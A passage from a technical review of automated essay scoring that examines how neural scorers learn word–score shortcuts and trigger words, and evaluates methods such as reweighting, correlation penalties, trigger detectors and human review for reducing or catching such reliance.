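These two prompts may also share some vocabulary. The best-known trigger for prompt 5 is "loyalty gratitude friendship", and Jiang and colleagues reproduce an essay on that prompt whose writer says the memoir is about "friendship, trust, love, and caring". On prompt 4, "homesickness" is linked to the top score. If good answers to both prompts discuss feelings about home and family, a trigger could transfer because the topics overlap.

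General vocabulary is a broader explanation of the same kind. Words that strong students use on every topic would correlate with high scores on both prompts, so two scorers could learn separately to reward them. Common misspellings could similarly become triggers that lower scores. Triggers would still come from correlations, but those correlations would not have to be specific to one prompt. However, general vocabulary would not explain rare trigger words such as "tallet", which are unlikely to be typical of good school essays on any topic.

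Those words fit better with a weakness the scorers share. Every SkipFlow scorer starts from the same GloVe word vectors, so an unusual word has the same unusual vector in each, and similar training could make the scorers respond to it similarly. Leftover random weights would not have this effect by themselves, because they differ between scorers.

Testing triggers across scorer designs would help decide between these explanations. A trigger made of general academic words should work on a BERT-based scorer as well as on SkipFlow, and should correlate with high scores on the new prompt. If the cause lies in the GloVe vectors, the trigger should work on other SkipFlow scorers but usually fail on BERT, which doesn't use them. Singla and colleagues report neither comparison. Their results make it doubtful that every trigger depends on its own prompt's vocabulary, but don't strongly support either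 general vocabulary or a common weakness as the explanation.

### Separating content from quality

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate an essay's quality from its topic in automated scoring. BERT represents an essay as a vector, which has a length and a direction, and they trained the network so that the length would reflect quality and the direction would reflect the prompt.

With only two numbers per essay, a strong memoir essay might be (5, 0), a weak memoir essay (1, 0) and a strong essay about the building (0, 5). An arrow (a, b) has length √(a² + b²), so the arrows for both strong essays have length 5 and the arrow for the weak one has length 1. The two memoir arrows point in the same direction, and the building arrow points in a different one. Training penalizes the network when two essays of similar quality have arrows of different lengths, or when a strong and a weak essay have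 arrows too close in length. A similar penalty, based on the cosine of the angle between arrows, pushes arrows for the same prompt toward the same direction and arrows for different prompts toward different directions.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on ASAP and on TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 essays by English learners on eight argumentative prompts. These are the average QWK results on held-out prompts:

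| Scorer | ASAP | TOEFL11 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| BERT with quality and content separated | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Full system | 0.702 | 0.695 |

The full system adds further training on altered examples and a second network that compares the words of the essay with those of the prompt.

On ASAP, the arrow's direction could reflect anything that differs between prompts, including genre and score scale, so the gain can't be credited to topic alone. The TOEFL11 essays share one genre and one three-level scale, so topic is a more likely reason for the gain there. Another TOEFL11 result supports this explanation. As Jiang and colleagues added training prompts, BERT's QWK on the held-out prompt rose and then fell, even though it had more essays to learn from. They attribute the fall to content becoming mixed up with quality. Content here includes whole passages as well as words,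 and they did not test whether any particular word caused an error.

They also tried giving BERT the prompt along with the essay. Its QWK was 0.677 on TOEFL11, where all the questions follow the same template, but only 0.487 on ASAP, where they vary widely. Including the prompt seems to help only when the new prompt resembles the old ones.

Systems like this have several parts, so it is hard to tell which one causes an improvement. In *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, Li and Ng (2026) point out that few researchers have analysed why the best cross-prompt scorers work, and they study how the scorers' components affect each other. They also examine transductive learning, in which the scorer can learn from essays on the new prompt before anyone has scored them.

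### Hiding the words

A simpler way to keep a scorer from learning topic words is to hide them. *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer* (2020) describes a network that receives each word's part of speech instead of the word itself. The reasoning is that sentences that answer different prompts equally well can have very different meanings.

Do, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Prompt Generalization*, also use parts of speech and add information about grammar. A separate program corrects each essay and marks its corrections, and the scorer compares the original with the corrected version. They trained the scorer on seven ASAP prompts and tested it on the eighth, using both overall scores and scores for separate traits such as organisation.

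The average QWK across these scores rose from 0.560 to 0.570, and the QWK for conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, rose from 0.437 to 0.451. The QWK for the overall score barely changed, from 0.673 to 0.672. These gains are small, since results varied between training runs by more than 0.01. Do and colleagues also combined grammar information with existing methods that use the prompt and the links between traits, which raised the average from 0.586 to 0.591.

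The scorer takes only parts of speech as input, so a learned link between a topic word and a score can't explain its remaining errors. Conventions had the lowest agreement of all the scores, although spelling and punctuation depend less on the prompt than content does. If topic words were the main obstacle, conventions should have been among the easiest traits to score on a new prompt. However, parts of speech give little direct information about spelling. Human raters scored conventions on only four prompts, including a narrative one on which every scorer did poorly, so the comparison with other traits isn't entirely fair.

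### Training on two prompts and testing on eight

More recent results suggest that a large language model can score essays on new topics well after very little training. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 TOEFL essays. These essays answered two prompts, one about cooperation and the other about choosing subjects to study. The model then scored all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays, none of which answered either prompt.

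QWK averaged 0.702 across the eight prompts and ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730. It was 0.716 on the two prompts closest in theme to the training prompts and 0.698 on the other six. The share of correct classifications varied between prompts by no more than chance would produce. A model that relied heavily on words from its two training topics would probably have done noticeably better on related topics, though Gayed judged which topics were related without a formal measure.

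The overall result is also slightly higher than the 0.695 that Jiang and colleagues reached on the same collection after training on more than 8,000 essays from seven of its eight prompts. This shows that a strong cross-prompt result doesn't require a wide range of training prompts, but not that fewer prompts are better, because the two systems differ greatly in size. Gemma also received the rubric and the essay question with every essay, and its earlier training on general text may have taught it much of what it needed.

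In a previous experiment, the same kind of model had a QWK of 0.828 on essays about the two training prompts. The fall to 0.702 can't be traced to the new prompts, let alone to words, because the two figures use different scales. The earlier experiment compared scores in half-point steps, while TOEFL11 gives only a low, medium or high band. Predicting 2.5 for an essay that deserved a 2 is a small error on the half-point scale, but it puts the essay in the wrong TOEFL11 band.

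The writers' first languages made a clearer difference. Within each band, the model gave essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish between 0.21 and 0.33 points more on average than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The number of training essays from each language group didn't explain the pattern. The training set had similar numbers of essays by Korean speakers (56) and Spanish speakers (52), but the model scored essays by Korean speakers lower than average for their band and those by Spanish speakers higher.

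Gayed gives two possible explanations. The European writers may have been better within each broad band, or the model may have responded to features linked to the writers' first languages, such as sentence structure or typical errors. Word choice could be one of these features, but Gayed did not test individual words.

### New rubrics

Kumar and colleagues kept the type of essay the same and changed what the scores measured. They used 500 PERSUADE essays that people had scored from 0 to 4 under six rubrics for critical thinking, such as using counterarguments and evaluating evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on four rubrics and tested it on the other two, then rotated the rubrics until they had tested all six. The model received a written description of each rubric, including the new ones.

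Their main measure was macro F1. They also reported Krippendorff's alpha, which, like QWK, measures agreement beyond chance on an ordered scale. The figures are not directly comparable with the QWK results from other studies.

| Scorer | Macro F1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, test essays and rubrics both new | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| The same, also trained to predict six general traits | 0.403 | 0.363 |
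| Llama, trained on the test essays under the other rubrics | 0.431 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5, no training on scored essays | 0.450 | 0.476 |

The six traits include how clearly an essay states its claim and how well it links evidence to that claim. Learning to predict these traits helped the scorer when both the essays and the rubrics were new, perhaps because the traits are relevant to several rubrics.

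Training on the test essays helped more, even though their scores came from other rubrics. The model may not have become any better at applying the new rubrics. Students who evaluate evidence well often handle counterarguments well too, so a model that has memorized which essays scored highly under four rubrics can use that information to help predict scores under the other two.

A change of rubric could cause word-related errors that a change of prompt alone cannot. The new rubric applies to the same kind of essay, with the same vocabulary, so a word can be just as common as before and still lose its link with high scores. Kumar and colleagues did not examine individual words or report how accurately the model scored new essays under the rubrics it had learned. Their results show that scoring under a new rubric is difficult, but not how much the change of rubric reduced accuracy or whether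 word–score correlations contributed.

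## Ways to reduce or catch reliance on single words

To reduce or remove a scorer's reliance on a particular word, developers have to change the training essays or the training procedure. If they leave the scorer as it is, they can still look for essays that exploit it, or limit how much a wrong prediction affects the final score.

### Balancing words across score bands

The most direct remedy is to remove the word–score correlation from the training data. Developers could drop essays until the word is equally common in every score band.

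Balancing even one word can mean discarding a lot of data. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays with 100 in the top band, the common word appears in 300 essays, 60 of them (20%) in the top band. Of the 700 essays without the word, 40 (5.7%) are in the top band. To make these shares equal by dropping top-band essays with the word, developers would have to drop about 45 of the 60, which is almost half of the scorer's 100 top-band examples. Keeping all 60 but giving each about a quarter of its normal weight in the training loss would have a similar effect.

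Those 60 essays contain hundreds of other words, whose correlations would change too, so balancing a second word could unbalance the first. Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection also applies, because a scorer can still learn from phrases after single words are balanced.

Balancing can also remove valid evidence. If "habitat" is equally common in good and bad training essays, the scorer may give less credit to a student who explains what happens to animals when a forest disappears. The method makes most sense for words that don't reflect quality, such as a character's name from a source text. Even then, it removes only the reliance learned from the scored essays, not any bias the underlying network already had.

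### Controlled rewrites

Developers could also keep all the essays and add altered copies. To weaken the effect of "habitat", they could copy a strong essay, replace the word with "the places where animals live" and keep the high score. They could also add "habitat" to the last line of a weak essay and keep the low score. A scorer that relies on the word would make errors on these copies, and training on them would reduce those errors.

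*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) is the closest published example, but it addresses a different problem, unfairly low scores for people learning English. The method trains a scorer to represent essays with equivalent meanings in similar ways. This reduced the bias and raised agreement with human scores, which the paper attributes to less reliance on surface signs of second-language writing. Overall, scores fell slightly, by about 0.03, and the paper suggests recalibrating them.

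Two essays in a writing test can mean the same thing and deserve different scores because one has better grammar or more precise vocabulary. A rewritten essay should therefore keep the original score only if a rater using the rubric would give both versions that score.

Developers can also train on essays that contain known trigger words, a form of adversarial training. Singla and colleagues chose to detect triggers instead because, they said, earlier attempts at adversarial training had not worked for automated scorers. Even if a scorer learns to ignore one set of triggers, a new search may find others.

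### Less weight for examples with biased words

Du, Yan and colleagues tried changing the training procedure. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, kept every training example but gave less weight to those with "biased" words, meaning words that mostly occur with one label. They measured this with the share of a word's examples that have a given label:

d(w, c) = (examples with word w and label c) / (examples with word w)

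In their main analysis, they counted a word as biased if it appeared in at least three examples and at least 80% of those examples had the same label. In one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether two Chinese questions mean the same thing. The word for "handy" appeared in 35 pairs of questions, 33 of which (94%) had the same label, so it counted as biased.

The bias of a word also depends on how often it occurs:

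b(w) = max d(w, c) + α f(w)

Here f(w) is the number of examples with the word, and α sets how much frequency matters. An example's bias, b, is the average over its biased words, and its weight in the training loss is

weight = 1 − β (b − b_min) / (b_max − b_min)

If β is 0.5, the most biased example counts half as much as one with no biased words.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data and on harder data meant to expose shortcuts.

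| Task | Ordinary data, normal training | Ordinary data, reweighted | Harder data, normal training | Harder data, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching questions | 87.2% | 87.9% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.8% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 59.3% |
| Positive or negative opinion | 95.5% | 95.5% | 65.8% | 67.5% |

The gains on the harder data were less than two points, so most of the weakness remained. One reason may be that the weights depend on the words in an example and not on its label. The two "handy" pairs with the less common label lose weight along with the other 33, even though they could teach the model not to rely on the word. If none of these 35 pairs contains another biased word, the label split is still 33 to 2 after reweighting.

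Many words also pass the three-example threshold by chance. If two labels are equally common, a word unrelated to the label and found in exactly three examples has a one-in-four chance of appearing with the same label all three times.

This weighting would also be harder to apply to essays. It is rare for 80% of the essays containing a common word to have the same score, so developers would need to group the scores first. An essay of several hundred words might then contain dozens of biased words, and averaging over them would give most essays similar weights. In the opinion task, 95% of the training examples already contained at least one biased word.

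Later methods adjust what a model learns from suspect examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) compares the gradient from each training example with the gradient that would improve results on a separate validation set. If the two conflict, the method gives the example less weight and adjusts its gradient. It was slightly worse than simple filtering at identifying shortcut examples, but the resulting model's accuracy was 17.8 percentage points higher, which the paper attributes to correcting the examples instead of discarding them. The tests involved reasoning tasks. Applying the method to essay scoring would probably require a validation set in which the suspect words don't predict the score.

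### A penalty on correlation

Gao and colleagues turned their test for shortcuts, which compares a program's correlation with a feature to the human one, into a training penalty. In symbols, a shortcut is present when

ρ(ŷ, z) ≫ ρ(y, z)

where ŷ stands for the program's scores, y for the human scores and z for a feature such as the number of words. The symbol ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists:

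ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of responses and dᵢ is the difference between response i's ranks in the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists are in the same order and −1 if they are in opposite orders.

They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a successor of BERT, on transcripts of 39,490 spoken responses by people learning English. For comparison, they also tested Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, without training it on the scores. These are the rank correlations on the 3,209 test responses:

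| Source of scores | With human scores | With number of words | With number of different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

ModernBERT's scores correlated with word count much more strongly than human scores did. Random error in the human scores is unlikely to explain the gap. By a rough calculation, such error would have to account for 43% of the variation in human scores, and even a perfect scorer would then agree with the raters only about as well as ModernBERT did. Gao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's scores correlated less strongly with length because Qwen had no chance to learn shortcuts specific to this task.

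To reduce the reliance, they trained ModernBERT to minimise

L = −ρ(ŷ, y) + λ ρ(ŷ, z)

The first term rewards agreement with the human ranking, and the second penalises correlation with the feature, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Suppose one version of the program has correlations of 0.76 with human scores and 0.87 with word count, and another has 0.74 and 0.66. If λ is 0, the first version has the lower loss, −0.76 against −0.74. If λ is 0.13, the losses are −0.647 and −0.654, so training favours the second version.

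Ranks make scores from 1 to 6 comparable with word counts above 100. But ranks change in jumps, which gradient-based training can't handle, so Gao and colleagues used a smooth approximation. The loss depends only on the order of the predictions, so developers still have to convert the predictions into marks on the test's scale.

With λ at about 0.13, the correlation with word count fell to the human level. Gao and colleagues describe accuracy at that point as competitive. With a stronger penalty, accuracy and the correlation with word count fell more sharply. The correlation with the number of different words followed a similar pattern, although the penalty didn't target it. The correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence hardly changed until λ was high, which suggests that the penalty wasn't simply making the program worse at everything.

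In a repeat of the experiment, a program that scores the audio directly gave scores that had a correlation of 0.71 with speaking time, compared with 0.45 for human scores. The correlation fell to the human level when λ was about 0.17, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

Test developers have to choose whether a program should rely on a feature as much as human scorers do, or less, to discourage cheating. Better speakers usually say more, so a program that largely ignores length loses evidence about honest test-takers. Even matching the human scorers may mean relying on length slightly too little. If random error makes up 20% of the variation in human scores, a scorer without that error would have a correlation of about 0.74 with word count, compared with 0.66 for the human scores.

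The penalty reduces reliance on single words during training, at least as measured by correlation. Gao and colleagues didn't test padded or repetitive responses, so it's unclear how much the penalty would reduce what a speaker gains from them.

### Thousands of words instead of one feature

The method lets developers add a separate penalty for each of several features, but Gao and colleagues tested only one feature at a time. Extending it to every word in a vocabulary would be difficult.

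Most words are rare, and training calculates the correlation on small batches. Some of Gao and colleagues' batches had 64 responses. If a word appears in 1% of essays, about half of the batches that size won't contain it, so the correlation will be undefined. If one essay in the batch contains it, the correlation can be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.2, depending only on where that essay ranks.

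The penalty also works in one direction only. A misspelling such as "presendent" already has a negative correlation with the predicted score, and the formula would push it lower, making the scorer harsher. Developers could penalise the squared difference between the program's correlation and the human one instead:

λ (ρ(ŷ, z) − ρ(y, z))²

This would work in both directions and would stop at the human level, but it would not make rare words any easier to measure.

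Thousands of penalties could also outweigh accuracy. With 5,000 words and a λ of 0.13 for each, the penalties would together have a weight of 650, compared with 1 for agreement with the raters. Under the original formula, any scorer that ranks good essays highly would also incur penalties for words that good writers ordinarily use. No penalty of this kind can reduce reliance on a trigger word that never appears in the training essays, which may be the case for "yawing".

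A more practical option would be to summarise an essay's vocabulary in one number, such as Attali's differential word use, and penalise excess correlation between that number and the scorer's output. Every essay has a value for this number, so the rarity of individual words is mostly no longer a problem. The penalty could stop a scorer from relying too heavily on vocabulary overall, but the scorer could still overvalue "habitat" and undervalue another word.

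For a short list of suspect words, an older method may be more suitable. It penalises the gradient of the score with respect to a chosen input, as Gao and colleagues explain. The method could target a word directly because words are part of the input, but it doesn't work for length because models like ModernBERT never receive a word count.

### Detecting trigger words

Detectors flag suspicious essays without changing the scorer. Singla and colleagues built one that uses the unusually high attributions of trigger words. A small neural network takes the attributions of all the words in an essay, in order, and classifies the essay as containing a trigger or not.

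The detector was trained on essays with some triggers and tested on essays with others. Its average accuracy was 94.3% across three scorers and eight prompts, with 600 test essays per prompt. A detector that used BERT's representation of the essay instead of attributions did much worse. Its accuracy on prompt 2 was 71%, compared with 90% for the attribution-based detector. The attribution pattern therefore seems to carry over to new triggers, though the same search method produced both the training and test triggers.

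Half of the test essays contained triggers, a far higher share than a real examination would have. On prompt 2, the detector found 99% of the essays with triggers, and 84% of its flags were correct. That implies it wrongly flagged about 19% of normal essays. If 100 of 10,000 real essays contained triggers, the detector would catch 99 of them but also flag nearly 1,900 normal ones, so only about one flag in 20 would be correct.

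Singla and colleagues also built a detector for nonsense and scrambled text. They trained the language model GPT-2 on normal essays, measured how well it predicted the text of each new essay, and flagged essays with unusual values. On the three prompts they report, the detector caught 98% to 100% of shuffled essays, every BABEL essay, and 80% to 83% of essays with synonyms substituted. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of normal essays.

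In a pilot study, Singla and colleagues asked three language-testing experts and 20 potential test-takers to fool the scorer of a major testing company. The participants tried nonsense, repetition, invented words and trigger words, among other tricks. The researchers measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of tricks caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector. F1 averaged 0.89 for most strategies but only 0.48 for bad grammar and partial repetition of the question.

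Ungrammatical answers and answers that repeat the question are hard to identify as cheating because honest students write them too. Weak writers make grammatical mistakes, and many students begin by restating part of the question. A student who works a favoured word into a sensible sentence would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

### Filtering nonsense and templates

Cahill and colleagues built a detector for BABEL essays for ETS, using the features that e-rater already calculates. They trained it on about 165,000 BABEL and genuine essays, and it classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. BABEL essays were easy to separate because their values for vocabulary sophistication were so extreme that they didn't overlap with those of genuine essays.

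Cahill and colleagues then ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests. They report 76 flags in their abstract, but the figures for the five tasks add up to 90, with 76 on one task alone. Either way, the detector flagged fewer than one essay in 4,800. Human raters had scored all but one of the 90 at 1 or lower or judged them unscorable. The detector therefore does little harm to competent writers, but this result is little help in estimating how many students use less extreme tricks.

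A more general measure is also poor at detecting single words. Cahill and colleagues estimated how closely the words in an essay relate to each other by averaging the similarity of every pair. On an opinion task for English learners, genuine essays averaged 0.132, with a standard deviation of 0.016, and BABEL essays averaged 0.093. If a student added three unrelated words to an essay with 150 content words, only about 4% of the pairs would involve the new words, so the average would fall by roughly 0.0015, or a tenth of a standard deviation. A filter sensitive enough to detect that change would also flag a large share of genuine essays.

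Memorised templates are a more realistic form of cheating than BABEL essays. A template is a prepared essay full of impressive vocabulary, with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for the Pearson Test of English. The detector compares short stretches of each response with known templates and the question, allowing for small differences, and measures how much of the text is the test-taker's own.

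They avoided training a detector on word counts or fine-tuning a network like BERT for the task, because the detector could overfit to the templates in its training data and so have the same weakness as the scorer.

In a test on 106 responses, the detector found 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. After the detector's release, test-takers switched to new templates, some on the advice of social media influencers, and detection rates fell until Pearson updated the system.

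Samant and colleagues saw an encouraging change in online advice, which increasingly told test-takers that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they needed to write about the topic in correct English. Catching exploitation can therefore change how people prepare, even though the scorer still responds to impressive words in the same way. But this detector would have almost nothing to match if a student memorised individual words instead of sentences.

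### Confining a language model to one component

Test developers can also limit how much any one program influences the final score. The Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into several components. According to Huang and colleagues, a language model's rating can affect only the component it belongs to. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* lists four criteria for writing: content, coherence, grammar and vocabulary.

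If each component counted for a quarter of the score, a memorised word that raised the vocabulary rating by two points would raise the total by only half a point. The scoring system would still rely on the word, but developers could see which component had caused the rise.

This protection is weaker if the same word affects several ratings. Huang and colleagues found that their language models didn't assess vocabulary and grammar independently. A program that rates content might also respond to impressive vocabulary, so a single word could earn points in more than one component. The design controls where each rating enters the total, but not what influences the rating. Duolingo trained its system on scored answers, so the system may separate the components better than Huang and colleagues' models did.

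Duolingo adds a check at scoring time that gives very low scores to answers that are off topic, contain little meaningful language or rely heavily on repetition. A relevant answer with a few well-chosen words would not fit any of these descriptions.

### Sending essays to human raters

It is safer to give flagged essays a second reading, as ETS already does in high-stakes tests, than to penalise them automatically. According to Cahill and colleagues, ETS also usually discards e-rater's score when it is far from the human score. Comparing the two scores can catch exploitation that no detector recognises, but only if a person reads every essay.

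Comparing human and machine scores will also miss small gains. Two honest raters often differ by a point, so an extra half point from a memorised word would look like ordinary disagreement. If the final score is the average of one human score and one machine score, the student would still gain a quarter of a point.

If people read only flagged essays, their workload depends on the number of false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, they would have to read almost 2,000 to find 99 with triggers. A stricter threshold would reduce the workload but leave more essays with triggers unflagged.

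Human raters can miss memorised material too. Samant and colleagues report that a rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognises the template only after reading nearly identical wording several times. In one exercise with 4,000 responses, two readings agreed only 77% of the time on whether a response used a template.
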